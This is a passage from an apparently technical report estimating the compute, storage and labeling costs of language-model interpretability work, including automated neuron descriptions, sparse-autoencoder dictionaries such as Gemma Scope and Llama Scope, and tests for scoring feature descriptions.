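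The annotator also wrote only about three descriptions per neuron, while the explainer wrote 25. The first few extra candidates help a lot, so an expert who wrote 25 might well have done better than the explainer.

No one could afford that patience for a whole model. At 3.6 minutes each, describing one polarity of every neuron would take

458,752 × 3.6 / 60 ≈ 27,500 hours,

which is nearly 14 years of full-time work for one person, and both polarities would take twice as long. To match the price of the automated catalog, the annotator would have to accept 38 cents an hour.

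### What the bill leaves out

The $21,125 covers only writing and scoring the candidates. It doesn't include collecting the excerpts, fine-tuning the models or paying the staff.

The cost of collecting the excerpts can be estimated from the scoring speed. The simulator took 0.45 seconds to score one candidate on 25 excerpts of up to 95 tokens. It processed each excerpt together with a description, for a total of roughly 3,100 tokens, or about 7,000 tokens per second on one A100. The model under study is the same size as the simulator, so it should process text at a similar speed.

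The amount of text the model processed is less certain. Choi and colleagues write that the three parts of their data contained equal numbers of web and chat excerpts. If this means that they matched the million conversations with a million web excerpts, the model had to process at most 190 million tokens, which would take 7.5 GPU hours and cost $13. If they instead cut the full 10 billion tokens of web text into 65-token pieces and added the 30-token opening to each, the total is 14.7 billion tokens, which would take about 580 GPU hours and cost $1,040. The lower figure is probably too low in any case, because recording the activations of 458,752 neurons and keeping track of the strongest slows processing. But even the higher figure would add only 5 percent to the bill.

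Fine-tuning was cheaper still. The training set for GPT-4o mini had 4,000 examples of about 2,200 tokens each, so one pass over them at $3.00 per million training tokens costs about $27. It may have been free, since OpenAI was giving every organization 2 million training tokens a day for this model until September 23, 2024. Producing the examples cost more, with about $70 for the ordinary GPT-4o mini to write 200,000 candidates and about $45 for the simulator to score them. The two simulators were trained on about 117,000 short sequences in total, which would take a few GPU hours.

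These estimates cover the runs that produced the catalog, but not the experiments used to develop the method. To compare prompt formats, numbers of examples and values of k, the team had to generate and score many candidate descriptions that never entered the database. The largest omitted cost is almost certainly staff time. Six people are named on the write-up, and a few months of their pay would easily exceed the whole computing bill. A group that reuses the method avoids much of that expense, so $21,125 is a fair guide to what it would pay to make a second catalog for a model of this size.

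### What the descriptions miss

The most serious limitation is that the descriptions come from only the strongest excerpts. By the lowest estimate of the dataset's size, each of its three parts holds about 670,000 excerpts, so the 20 strongest in one part are the top 0.003 percent. A neuron may respond differently to the rest. Choi and colleagues observed that some of the model's behavior depends on activations well below this range. When they traced an output back to the neurons that contributed most to it, those neurons' activations were often outside the top range, so the catalog's descriptions might not apply when someone uses them to explain a particular answer.

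The problem can't be seen in the scores, because most of the test excerpts come from the same top range. The average of 0.61 therefore mainly reflects extreme activations. The team says the same pipeline could describe weaker activations too. Describing one more range of activation strengths separately, with 25 candidates per polarity, would cost about another $21,000.

The weakness of simulation scores for overly broad descriptions also showed up in practice. When the team used the catalog to build a tool for examining and steering the model, they found neurons labeled as about the Bible that were active on text with no biblical content. They concluded that such uses need more precise descriptions and a score that tests whether a neuron stays inactive on related text where the description doesn't apply. The random excerpts in the test will rarely include such text, so someone would have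 to find or write it for each neuron, and the current total doesn't include that cost.

The simulator learned from pairs of descriptions and activations, so it may associate certain wordings with certain activations in ways that mean nothing to a human reader. Selecting the best of 25 descriptions would then favor those that score well with the simulator, even if they don't help people who use the catalog. The comparison with the expert is somewhat reassuring, because neurons with high-scoring automated descriptions also tended to have high-scoring human ones. Choi and colleagues suggest training a future simulator on activations predicted by people, which would make it more trustworthy but require some of the human labor that the method was meant to avoid.

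The average description score also varies with depth, falling from layer 1 to layer 11 and rising afterwards. In layers 14 to 18 and the last two layers, many neurons have good descriptions and many have poor ones, with fewer in between. Every neuron received 25 candidate descriptions, so much of the money went on neurons that the method can't describe well. It might be cheaper to write five candidates for every neuron and continue only where the scores are still improving, but the team didn't try this.

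### Repeating the work on a newer model

Transluce does not appear to have made a similar catalog for a newer model. As of July 2026, it lists 14 models on the sharing site Hugging Face, including the explainer and simulator from October 2024, but no neuron explainer for a newer model. Several later entries are for explaining features, but their names still refer to Llama-3.1-8B. The entries for Alibaba's newer Qwen3-8B have names that refer to other tasks.

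A lab that has never fine-tuned a model on OpenAI's platform can no longer follow the original method exactly, because it cannot train GPT-4o mini on winning descriptions. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, the company closed fine-tuning to such organizations on May 7, 2026, and existing customers will be unable to start new fine-tuning jobs from January 6, 2027.

Two substitutes look cheaper than the original explainer. One is an 8B explainer run on rented GPUs. At 7,000 tokens per second, reading the same 50.8 billion tokens would take about 2,000 GPU hours and cost $3,600, and writing the descriptions would take some extra time. Transluce's 8B explainer scored slightly better than the fine-tuned GPT-4o mini, but it was trained on one model's neurons, so it would need testing before anyone relied on it for another model.

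The other substitute is a newer commercial model without fine-tuning. OpenAI's more recent price list has GPT-6 Luna, its cheapest current text model, at $0.10 per million input tokens and $0.50 per million output tokens. At those prices, the explainer's work would cost about $5,400 instead of $15,951 if the new model splits text into about the same number of tokens. A lab could find out whether the new model would also need fewer than 25 candidates by fitting the power law to a sample of 2,000 neurons. With 50 candidates for each polarity, writing the descriptions for such a sample would cost less than $50, and scoring them would cost about the same if a suitable simulator already existed.

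## What must be paid before a dictionary can be labelled?

A dictionary must be trained before its features can be labelled, and that training costs money. At the GPU prices Transluce paid, the compute to train all of Gemma Scope would cost at least $250,000, not including any feature descriptions. That is about twelve times the cost of the neuron catalog for Llama-3.1-8B.

### One dictionary

A dictionary's encoder and decoder each have about d × M weights, where d is the length of the activation vector and M is the width. Applying a weight to a token takes one multiplication and one addition, so reconstructing one vector takes 4 × d × M operations. Working out how to change the weights takes about 8 × d × M more. The total is

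operations per token ≈ 12 × d × M

Gemma 2 9B has activation vectors of 3,584 numbers in the residual stream. For a dictionary with 131,072 features, trained on 8 billion tokens, the formula gives

12 × 3,584 × 131,072 ≈ 5.6 × 10⁹ operations per token

5.6 × 10⁹ × 8 × 10⁹ tokens ≈ 4.5 × 10¹⁹ operations

Lieberum and colleagues report a speed that can be used to check this. They processed a batch for a dictionary of this size in 45 milliseconds on eight of Google's TPUv3 chips. At 4,096 tokens per batch, 8 billion tokens make about 1.95 million batches, which take just over 24 hours at that speed. They also report that the chips ran at 50.8 percent of capacity. The formula gives 52 percent if each chip's peak is the usual figure of 123 trillion operations per second.

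The dollar estimate assumes that an A100 GPU runs at 125 trillion operations per second, 40 percent of its 16-bit peak of 312 trillion. This seems realistic, because Transluce's scoring speed works out at about 112 trillion. At the assumed speed, the example dictionary takes 100 GPU hours, which cost $180 at Transluce's price of $1.79 per hour.

Lieberum and colleagues used 32-bit precision, which would at least double the training time on an A100. But He and colleagues trained Llama Scope in a 16-bit format and saw no loss of accuracy, so the lower price is a fair guide for a new project.

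### All of Gemma Scope

One such dictionary for each of the 42 layers and three sites of Gemma 2 9B would cost about $22,600, slightly more than Transluce spent on describing every neuron in a model of similar size. (The attention vectors are a little longer than 3,584, which would add about 5 percent.)

Lieberum and colleagues trained the Gemma Scope dictionaries with 16,384 features on 4 billion tokens, those with about a million features on 16 billion, and the rest on 8 billion. The same formula gives a total of 1.17 × 10²² operations for all 431 dictionaries, counting one sparsity level for each. The six dictionaries with about a million features account for 30 percent of that total, while the 204 narrowest ones on the base models account for 4 percent.

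The published total is higher. Lieberum and colleagues report using over 20 percent of the training compute of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, which has 175 billion parameters and was trained on about 300 billion tokens. Training a language model takes about six operations per parameter per token, so GPT-3 took about 3.15 × 10²³ operations, and 20 percent of that is 6.3 × 10²². Google DeepMind (2024), announcing Gemma Scope, put the total at about 15 percent of the training compute of Gemma 2 9B. With 9 billion parameters and the 8 trillion training tokens usually given for that model, this is about 6.5 × 10²² operations, close to the GPT-3-based figure.

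Most of the difference comes from the extra sparsity levels. Scaling the total for 431 dictionaries up to the 2,000 sets of weights in the release gives 5.4 × 10²² operations. Producing the activations with the Gemma models and doing trial runs could account for the rest.

| What is trained | Sets of weights | Operations | A100 hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One 131,072-feature dictionary, Gemma 2 9B | 1 | 4.5 × 10¹⁹ | 100 | $180 |
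| The same for every layer and site | 126 | 5.7 × 10²¹ | 12,600 | $22,600 |
| Gemma Scope, one sparsity level | 431 | 1.17 × 10²² | 26,000 | $46,600 |
| Gemma Scope, published total | over 2,000 | at least 6.3 × 10²² | 140,000 | $251,000 |

A group that wanted only one sparsity level, and knew which one, could train the equivalent of Gemma Scope for less than a fifth of the full price. These figures exclude staff and storage costs.

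### Storing the activations

Lieberum and colleagues saved about 20 pebibytes (22.5 million gigabytes) of activations to disk. Activations from a single site in one layer of the 9B model take up about 100 tebibytes for 8 billion tokens, because each token produces 3,584 four-byte numbers.

Large cloud companies charge roughly $0.02 per gigabyte per month for ordinary storage, so storing 20 pebibytes would cost $450,000 a month. One month of storage would cost more than all the computing. A company with its own data centers pays much less. If hard drives cost $20 per terabyte, $450,000 would buy enough to hold one copy of the data, and the drives would last for years.

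This difference affects whether it is cheaper to store activations or regenerate them. Lieberum and colleagues calculated that keeping activations for 10 to 100 days is typically at least ten times cheaper than regenerating them once, though the exact numbers depend on the model and the infrastructure. Running Gemma 2 9B over 8 billion tokens takes about 1.4 × 10²⁰ operations, at two per parameter per token, and would cost about $570 on rented A100s. Storing the result for one site on drives that last five years costs about $1.20 a day, not counting electricity or backup copies. At these prices, storage costs $12 for 10 days, which fits their claim, but $120 for 100 days, which is only about five times cheaper than regenerating. Rented storage would cost about $730 for 10 days, more than regenerating the activations.

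Regenerating the activations once is rarely enough, however. Every site in the 9B model has dictionaries of two widths, each at four or five sparsity levels. If each training run generated its own activations, stopping the model at the layer it needed, the runs for an average site would cost about $2,000 in model computation alone. Renting the storage for a month costs about $2,200, so even at cloud rates the two methods are nearly equal in price.

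Stored activations also make research more flexible, because they let Lieberum and colleagues try different sparsity levels and retrain dictionaries whenever they liked. They recommend generating activations during training instead when disk space is limited, the disks are too slow, or the settings are known in advance. In that last case, a lab can train every version at once on the same activations and then discard them.

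Slow disks can seriously delay training because dictionaries are small networks that process data quickly. Training one dictionary on the 9B model without waiting for data requires reading more than a gibibyte per second. Lieberum and colleagues therefore built shared servers that read each site's activations once and passed them to several training runs. When a run fell behind, the servers reread the data to supply what it had missed.

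### Generating activations during training

Llama Scope generated activations during training because the team lacked the storage to save them all beforehand. A token of text takes up 2 bytes, but its activation vector in Llama-3.1-8B takes up about 8,000 bytes. The training program runs the language model until a buffer is full of activations, shuffles them and trains the dictionary on them. Once training has used half the buffer, the program runs the model again to refill it.

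They report that a single A100 can train dictionaries on an 8B model in this way, whereas saving the activations beforehand would require about 2 terabytes of storage and a disk speed of 500 megabytes per second. Two terabytes would hold the 8B model's activations for only about 240 million tokens, so they must mean either a store that is refilled or a much shorter run than any in Gemma Scope.

Running the language model may cost more than training the dictionary. For a dictionary with 16,384 features on the middle layer of Gemma 2 9B, training on 4 billion tokens would cost about $11, and running the lower half of the model to supply those tokens would cost $143. With 131,072 features and 8 billion tokens, training would cost $180 and running the model $287. A lab with little storage therefore saves a lot by training many dictionaries from one pass of the model, if they all fit in memory.

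The formula also applies to Llama Scope, a set of 256 dictionaries for the same model as the neuron catalog. Training all 256 costs about $4,100 per billion tokens. Computing the activations adds $8,200 per billion tokens if each dictionary has its own pass through, on average, half the model.

The 32 narrower dictionaries on the MLP output have only slightly more features than the model has neuron sides, and they are much cheaper. Training them on 8 billion tokens would cost about $1,600. Generating the activations would cost about $500 with one shared pass, or $8,200 with a separate pass for each layer. The total would be about $2,100 to $9,800.

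### Gemma Scope 2

In December 2025, DeepMind released dictionaries for all five sizes of its Gemma 3 models, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. According to Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025), the project stored about 110 petabytes of data and trained more than a trillion parameters. The data is nearly five times as much as for the original Gemma Scope and would cost $2.2 million a month to keep on rented storage.

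The technical paper has the same title. In it, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) list dictionaries of about 16,000 and 256,000 features for every layer, at the same three sites as before. With the layer counts usually given for Gemma 3, this comes to

188 layers × 3 sites × (16,384 + 262,144) ≈ 157 million features

at one sparsity level, and the release has two. Wider dictionaries on selected layers come on top of this, as do transcoders for every layer and versions of everything for the instruction-tuned models. For some combinations, McDougall and colleagues also trained dictionaries from several seeds, which the original Gemma Scope lacks.

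The 157 million features have about 1.08 trillion weights in total. If each dictionary saw 8 billion tokens, training them all would take 5.2 × 10²² operations and cost about $206,000. Including the second sparsity level would double that. These estimates cover only the ordinary dictionaries on the base models, so the full release probably cost several times $206,000.

Some of the new dictionaries span several layers to capture features that the model builds up over more than one layer, which separate dictionaries would split into pieces. A cross-layer transcoder, for example, takes the inputs of all the MLPs and predicts all their outputs. A feature read at one layer can contribute to the output of that layer and every later one, so the number of weights grows with the square of the number of layers. McDougall and colleagues trained cross-layer transcoders only for the two smallest models,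 but trained dictionaries covering four layers for all five model sizes.

### The Qwen dictionaries

The Qwen Team (2026) kept costs down in *Qwen-Scope* by training dictionaries only on the residual stream. The dictionaries cover every layer of seven Qwen models from Alibaba and range in width from about 32,000 to 128,000 features. Counting both sparsity levels, there are 544 dictionaries with 37 million features in total. By the formula, training all of them would cost about $6,000 per billion tokens.

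*Qwen-Scope* also shows that dictionaries for a bigger model do not always take more compute to train. Qwen3-30B-A3B is a mixture-of-experts model with 30 billion parameters, but its residual stream has only 2,048 numbers per token, half as many as that of Qwen3-8B. Since training compute depends on d, a dictionary of a given width takes half as much compute to train on the 30B model. However, representing the larger model equally well may take more features.

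A smaller project at Alibaba, *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026), had to be more selective. It used 14 H20 GPUs and a public ten-billion-token sample of educational web text, with a tenth set aside for evaluation. It covered all three sites in every layer of Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B, but only the residual stream of the first nine layers of Qwen3-8B.

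The 1.7B model alone has 336 dictionaries across two widths and two sparsity levels. If each were trained on all 9 billion tokens, the full set would take about 6,800 A100 hours, or three weeks on 14 GPUs. Training would take longer on H20s, which have about half the peak speed of A100s.

### Why wide dictionaries cost so much

The formula is proportional to width, but wider dictionaries also need more training data. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, measured how many tokens it took for dictionaries of different widths to stop improving. The number grew roughly as M^0.6 for GPT-2 Small and M^0.65 for GPT-4. With the GPT-4 exponent, the cost of full training is proportional to

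M × M^0.65 = M^1.65

Going from 16,384 features to 131,072 would therefore multiply the cost by about 31, though the width grows only eightfold. Lieberum and colleagues only doubled the number of tokens over this step, so their cost grew 16-fold. Their wider dictionaries are probably further from the best result they could reach than their narrower ones. This may still be a sensible use of money, because Gao and colleagues favor stopping short of full convergence.

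Their largest dictionary has 16 million features, and they trained it on 40 billion tokens of GPT-4 activations. OpenAI has not published the length of GPT-4's activation vectors. Even if they were only as long as Llama-3.1-8B's, this dictionary would cost about $125,000 by the formula.

Some of that money can go on "dead" features, which never become active. Gao and colleagues cite an Anthropic dictionary with 34 million features, of which only 12 million were alive after training, so each usable feature cost nearly three times as much as the width suggests. In their own experiments, up to 90 percent of features died when the researchers took no steps to prevent it. They reduced this to 7 percent in their largest dictionary by initializing the encoder as the transpose of the decoder and training dead features to account for the remaining reconstruction error.

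### Ways to cut the bill

Skipping multiplications by zero could save the most computation. If 60 of 131,072 features are active, the decoder needs only those 60 columns, and most of the weight updates can be skipped too. That leaves mainly the encoder's first calculation, 2 × d × M, which is a sixth of the full formula. Actual savings are smaller because GPUs are less efficient at reading scattered columns. McDougall and colleagues used software of this kind for their multi-layer dictionaries, which made computation grow roughly in proportion to the number of layers rather than to its square.

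Starting from an existing dictionary also helps. For the instruction-tuned models, McDougall and colleagues fine-tuned the base models' dictionaries on chat data instead of training new ones, which made training converge faster. They initialized the multi-layer dictionaries from the features of single-layer ones. Joining these together produced many duplicates, so whenever they picked a feature, they ruled out the most similar ones in later layers. The directions were still fairly close to their starting points after training, which suggests that the single-layer features were a good start.

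Llama Scope improved the early part of training by keeping the 4,096 largest activations at the start and reducing the number to 50 over the first tenth of the run. In a test on layer 15, almost all features were in use throughout training with this schedule. Without it, features only began to activate about a third of the way through. Both runs ended with the same error, so the benefit is speed, which saves money only if a lab stops training earlier.

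A more drastic option is to train fewer dictionaries. In *Group-SAE*, Ghilardi, Belotti and colleagues (2024) trained one dictionary for several neighboring layers of the residual stream, since their activations are often similar. They measured the angle between the activations of each pair of layers on 10 million tokens and grouped the layers with the smallest angles between them. They then trained each shared dictionary on a billion tokens, taking each token's activation from a randomly chosen layer in the group.

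Training one dictionary per group of layers, instead of one per layer, reduces the compute required from A + L × T to A + G × T, where A is the compute needed to generate the activations, T is the compute needed to train one dictionary, L is the number of layers and G is the number of groups. Ghilardi and colleagues tested this on three small Pythia models. They left the last layer out of the groups because its activations are too different from those of the other layers.

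| Model | Layers grouped | Groups | Compute before (10¹⁸ operations) | Compute after | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 11 | 6 | 1.34 | 0.77 | 42.5% |
| Pythia-410M | 23 | 9 | 4.73 | 2.21 | 53.3% |
| Pythia-1B | 15 | 6 | 12.48 | 5.77 | 53.7% |

The compute saved, divided by the number of dictionaries saved, is within about 11 percent of 12 × d × M, so these results also support the formula.

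Sharing dictionaries between layers reduced quality modestly. The share of the activations' variance that the dictionaries failed to reconstruct rose by about 0.015, from between roughly 0.09 and 0.17. When Ghilardi and colleagues put the reconstructions back into the model, its prediction error was about 6 percent higher than normal, compared with about 5.5 percent for separate dictionaries. They also used the same reduced budget for a smaller dictionary at every layer, which raised the error by 7 to 8 percent, so sharing was the better use of that budget. Detection and fuzzing scores barely changed, although the researchers tested only 64 features per dictionary.

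Shared dictionaries would also save money on labeling, because the six for Pythia-1B have 60 percent fewer features than the 15 they replace. But Ghilardi and colleagues tested only the residual stream, in models of up to a billion parameters, and leave Llama and Gemma to future work. Attention and MLP outputs don't accumulate from layer to layer as the stream does, so those of neighboring layers may have less in common. If the method works only on the residual stream, it would save about a sixth of the total cost of a suite like Gemma Scope, by roughly halving the cost of a third of the dictionaries.

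## What does it cost to label and check dictionary features?

Paulo and colleagues at EleutherAI estimate that describing a million dictionary features costs about $200. At the prices in the same paper, testing those descriptions with both detection and fuzzing costs about $12,600, so a group with a small budget can label many more features than it can check.

### One description per feature

Paulo and colleagues run the language model and its dictionary over 10 million tokens of RedPajama-v2, a public collection of web text, and record where each feature is active. Llama 3.1 70B then reads 40 excerpts for each feature, with the activation strengths listed, and writes one description. Transluce generated 25 candidate descriptions for a neuron's positive activations and another 25 for its negative ones.

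The $200 for writing explanations of a million features looks low next to the paper's other prices. Each feature's prompt contains forty excerpts of 32 tokens, or 1,280 tokens, plus about 400 tokens of instructions if they are as long as in EleutherAI's earlier version. $200 would cover this only if the explainer cost no more than about $0.12 per million tokens, but the paper's scoring prices work out at $0.34 for the same Llama model. At that rate, writing the explanations would cost at least $580 per million features, which is still little compared with the cost of testing them.

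Paying for a more expensive explainer than Llama 70B seems to improve descriptions very little. The median fuzzing score was 0.76 for descriptions by Llama 70B and 0.75 for those by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a much more expensive model from Anthropic. Human descriptions also scored 0.75. Descriptions by the 8B version of Llama scored 0.70, and random descriptions scored 0.51. Paulo and colleagues say that Claude might have done better with prompts written for it. Showing the explainer 10 excerpts instead of 40 lowered the median from 0.76 to 0.73, and showing it 60 brought no further gain.

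### What each test costs

The following prices are for 100,000 features, with 100 excerpts per feature.

| Test | Tokens read per feature | Tokens written per feature | Cost with Llama 70B | Cost with Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fuzzing | 19,600 | 249 | $676 | $6,200 |
| Detection | 17,000 | 240 | $588 | $5,500 |
| Simulation, all at once | 104,900 | 5 | $3,600 | $31,500 |
| Simulation, token by token | 496,900 | 46,700 | $18,700 | $219,100 |

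Detection and fuzzing each take 20 prompts per feature, at five excerpts per prompt. Every prompt repeats the same instructions and worked examples, which make up 14,200 of the 19,600 tokens per feature in fuzzing and 11,900 of the 17,000 in detection. Each answer is a list of five ones and zeros, or about 12 tokens.

OpenAI's all-at-once simulation method reads the predictions off the scorer's probabilities. It uses about 1,050 input tokens per excerpt and almost no output tokens. When the probabilities aren't available, as with most commercial models, the scorer has to write out its predictions token by token, which takes about 5,000 input tokens and 467 output tokens per excerpt.

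Software can store the repeated part of a prompt so the model doesn't have to process it again. Paulo and colleagues count the repeated tokens but don't subtract this saving from their prices. If those tokens were free, fuzzing would cost about $190 and detection about $180, and the two versions of simulation would cost $600 and $3,200.

The paper's experiments used 200 excerpts per feature, 100 on which the feature was active and 100 on which it wasn't, which is twice as many as in its price table. Running both tests with that many excerpts would cost about $25,000 per million features.

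The cheapest test, embedding, costs about $50 per 100,000 features. A model with 400 million parameters converts the description and each excerpt into vectors. The description scores well if its vector is closer to the vectors of excerpts that activate the feature than to those of other excerpts. The model processes about 4,000 tokens per feature, at $0.13 per million tokens, and generates no text.

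Some forms of simulation are inexpensive. Transluce's fine-tuned simulator scored a description on 25 excerpts for $0.00023. At 100 excerpts per description, scoring 100,000 descriptions would cost about $90, less than detection with Llama 70B. However, the simulator was trained on neurons, so a group might have to train a new one for dictionary features.

### Whether the cheap tests are good enough

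To see which test people would agree with, Paulo and colleagues asked human raters how well 81 descriptions fitted 700 excerpts, on a scale from "not related" to a full account of the active tokens. They then computed the rank correlation between these ratings and each score:

| Test | Correlation with human ratings |
|---|---|
| Fuzzing | 0.69 |
| Simulation | 0.60 |
| Detection | 0.59 |
| Surprisal | 0.34 |
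| Embedding | 0.32 |

Surprisal measures whether a language model predicts the excerpts more easily after reading the description. With only 81 descriptions, fuzzing's lead over simulation could easily be chance, though the gap between the top three tests and the bottom two is more convincing. Simulation costs at least five times as much as fuzzing, but its scores agree no better with people's judgments. Embedding is cheap enough to still be useful for a first pass, and Paulo and colleagues suggest using it to separate clearly bad descriptions from good ones before paying for a better test.

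Some descriptions score well on one test and poorly on another. A description about web addresses with query parameters scored 0.97 on fuzzing but 0.19 on simulation. The fuzzing scorer only had to tell marked web addresses from other marked text, but the simulator had to predict which parts of an address activate the feature. Another description, about verbs that link a subject to additional information, scored 0.90 on fuzzing and 0.43 on detection. It identified the right kind of word, such as "is", but was too vague about the context.

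Paulo and colleagues introduced intervention scoring to test a feature's effect on the model's output. They amplify the feature while the model writes and check whether the description fits the resulting text. One feature in layer 32 of Gemma 2 9B makes the model produce words about reputation, although the text that activates it has no simple description. On average, features with low fuzzing scores did slightly better on intervention scoring, so some apparently bad features may just need a different kind of description. The paper gives no price for this test, which requires running the model under study again, as well as running a scorer, for every feature.

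### The lower estimate of July 2024

EleutherAI estimated in its July 2024 blog post that interpreting 1.5 million GPT-2 features would cost $1,300 with Llama 3.1 or $8,500 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, compared with about $200,000 for earlier methods. At the later paper's prices, writing the descriptions and running both tests with Llama would cost about $19,000.

The difference comes mainly from the number of excerpts scored. The blog post counts the tokens needed to write one description and score five excerpts. With Claude, the descriptions cost $3,400 per million features and the scoring costs $2,540. That comes to about $8,900 for 1.5 million features, close to the headline figure of $8,500, so the headline figures seem to include only one scoring prompt per feature. In the post's experiments, the scorer judged 70 excerpts in each of two tests, which takes 28 prompts of five excerpts. Interpreting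 all 1.5 million features that thoroughly would cost about $17,000 with Llama and $112,000 with Claude.

The $200,000 for earlier methods presumably includes simulation, which the post prices at $96,000 per million features with Claude, again for five excerpts. This price looks somewhat too high because the calculation counts 1,598 tokens as output that one table lists as part of the prompt, and Claude's output tokens cost five times as much as its prompt tokens. Correcting this gives about $78,000, or 31 times the price of detection or fuzzing with the same model. The paper also reports that token-by-token simulation costs about 30 times as much as the simpler tests. The ratio from the headline figures is more than 150, probably because they compare a cheap model with an expensive one.

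### Features that are rarely active

All these prices assume that a feature is active often enough to provide excerpts. In the Gemma Scope dictionaries with 131,072 features for the 9B model's residual stream, about 43 features are active on an average token. Over 10 million tokens, the average feature is therefore active about 3,300 times. But the average hides a large number of rare features, and how many there are depends on the text:

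| Dictionary width | Text | Tokens per passage | Active at most about 200 times | Never active |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 131,072 | RedPajama-v2 | 256 | 30% | 15% |
| 131,072 | RedPajama-v2 | 1,024 | not reported | 5% |
| 131,072 | The Pile | 256 | 15% | 1% |
| 16,384 | RedPajama-v2 | 256 | about 10% | not reported |

The Pile is an older public text collection, used here without its copyrighted parts. Paulo and colleagues consider it closer to what the dictionaries were trained on. Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing dictionary features, also lists the Pile and a passage length of 1,024 tokens in the configuration of one of these dictionaries. Many features therefore looked dead only because they were tested on the wrong text or on passages that were too short. The narrower dictionary has fewer rare features, so Paulo and colleagues think the wider one may have learned more features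 specific to its training data.

Excerpts are harder to find for rare features. The pipeline needs 40 excerpts to write a description and 100 more to test it, ideally spread over the whole range of activation strengths. A feature active on 200 tokens may barely provide enough, since several of those tokens can fall in the same excerpt. For a feature active once in 10 million tokens, finding 140 excerpts would take at least 1.4 billion tokens of text.

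Running Gemma 2 9B and the encoders of all 42 wide residual-stream dictionaries over 1.4 billion tokens would take about 180 hours on an A100. At the price Transluce paid, that would cost about $320, or $60 per million features. Storage is a bigger problem than computation, because the run would produce about 2.5 trillion activations, mostly from common features that already have plenty of excerpts. A lab would have to discard most of these activations during the run.

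Features that are never active add nothing to the cost of labeling, because there is nothing to send to the explainer. They still cost money to train, though, and they get no description. With 15 percent of features never active, each wide dictionary has nearly 20,000 of them.

### How Gemma Scope got its labels

The labels for Gemma Scope come from several explainers. EleutherAI, with Neuronpedia, released labels for the 9B model's residual-stream dictionaries at both main widths and for the narrower dictionaries on its MLP output. Those dictionaries have 6.9 million features, about a fifth of the 34 million in Gemma Scope. The explainer was Llama 3.1 70B, compressed to 4 bits per weight to save memory.

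Neuronpedia also produced its own labels with GPT-4o mini, using the prompt format from OpenAI's 2023 project. For one feature of a 2B dictionary on the MLP output, it shows only a GPT-4o mini label, "mentions of specific references or tagged entities". The excerpts for that dictionary came from 24,576 passages of 128 tokens, or about 3.1 million tokens in total. That is less than a third of EleutherAI's sample, so rare features would have been even harder to describe.

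In its late 2025 *fall update*, Neuronpedia announced new labels for many features, written with a prompt designed for reasoning models such as Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. The update lists 29 dictionaries, all on the residual stream, including the three for the 27B model. Together they have about 2 million features, or 6 percent of those in Gemma Scope.

A feature can now have several labels that don't agree. One feature in layer 31 of the instruction-tuned 9B model has three labels on Neuronpedia. The label from GPT-4o mini describes text that presents evidence or results from studies. The one from Gemini 2.0 Flash describes the words that follow, such as "of", "about" or "showed", and the one from Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite is "presenting many details". A user can't tell from the wording which is best.

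Nobody seems to have published the share of Gemma Scope features that still have no label. EleutherAI's release covers a fifth of them at most, and nobody appears to have totaled the GPT-4o mini labels. Neuronpedia's data is public, so someone could calculate the share from it. The share would almost certainly be much higher if the count included the extra sparsity levels.

At the prices Paulo and colleagues give, labeling all 34 million features would cost about $6,800, but running both tests on them would cost about $429,000, so it is unsurprising that few labels have scores. In *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, Chen (2026) checked the first 1,200 features of a layer-20 dictionary for Gemma 2 2B and found stored test results for only 12.

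The scores that do exist may measure the quality of descriptions less well than they appear to. Chen examined 1,001 fuzzing runs that Neuronpedia had stored for 500 GPT-2 features. In 91 percent of the activating excerpts, the most active token was exactly in the middle, because the software had cut the excerpts that way. A rule that ignores the description and answers "yes" whenever the middle token is marked reached a balanced accuracy of 0.979, where guessing gives 0.5. The language models that read the descriptions averaged 0.838. Neuronpedia doesn't store the marks, so Chen had to reconstruct them, but a rule based only on the number of marks did almost as well, at 0.969.

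The scorers don't seem to have exploited this flaw. In the few cases where the middle token pointed to the wrong answer, they rarely followed it. Chen also had a commercial model simulate 49 features on text cut at random places, so that position gave no clue to the answer. It scored 0.331 with the real descriptions and 0.013 with shuffled ones, so the descriptions clearly contained useful information. But a high fuzzing score is weak evidence for a description if a simple rule can sort the same excerpts. Chen recommends reporting the best such rule's score alongside the scorer's, which adds little to the cost because the rule needs no language model.

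### Cheaper ways to describe a feature

Some newer methods do without excerpts. Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *SAEVerbalizer*, trained a language model to describe a feature from its decoder direction alone. They give the model a short fixed prompt and, at one layer, add the feature's direction to the vectors of a few tokens:

h′ = h + α·n·v

h is a token's vector, v is the feature's direction scaled to length 1, n is the average length of the vectors at those tokens, and α, usually 0.2, sets the strength. They then fine-tuned the model's later layers until it responded with the feature's description. They trained it on Neuronpedia labels for Gemma Scope 2 features, after another language model had filtered the labels for quality.

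The results depend heavily on the size of the model. Meng and colleagues had a language model judge whether each new description agreed with the feature's Neuronpedia label. For the 27B model at layer 16, trained on 48,000 labels, the two agreed for 52 percent of features that passed the ordinary filter and 56 percent of those that passed a stricter one. Agreement reached 80 percent for a small set of features that Gemma Scope 2's training method prioritizes. No version of the 1B model exceeded 20 percent on the ordinary set. Disagreement doesn't always mean the new description is worse. For one feature labeled "lasting, enduring, eternal states" on Neuronpedia, the trained model wrote "forever", which was the most active token in every top excerpt.

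Meng and colleagues give no cost in dollars. If the prompt and description for each feature total 100 tokens, a 27B model would need about 12 A100 hours, or $21, per million features at the speed assumed for training dictionaries. The real cost would be higher because GPUs generate text less efficiently than they process it, but the method could still save most of the $200 for writing descriptions. That saving is small compared with the $12,600 for testing, and a lab that wants scores still has to collect excerpts. The method can also describe features that are never active in the sample, which may be a more important advantage.

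The trained model can also be reused without further training. The 27B version reached 64 percent agreement with the labels for a different dictionary at the same site. Training on just 1,500 labels gave 36 percent agreement on the original dictionary. But the method needs good initial labels, and Meng and colleagues acknowledge that producing them takes a lot of compute.

*SAEExplainer* (2026) takes a similar approach but also trains the model to prefer better descriptions over worse ones. Its sample descriptions for Gemma 2 features are specific, such as PHP code that hashes passwords with the bcrypt algorithm. As far as Meng and colleagues know, the trained models aren't public, so other labs can't use them for labeling.

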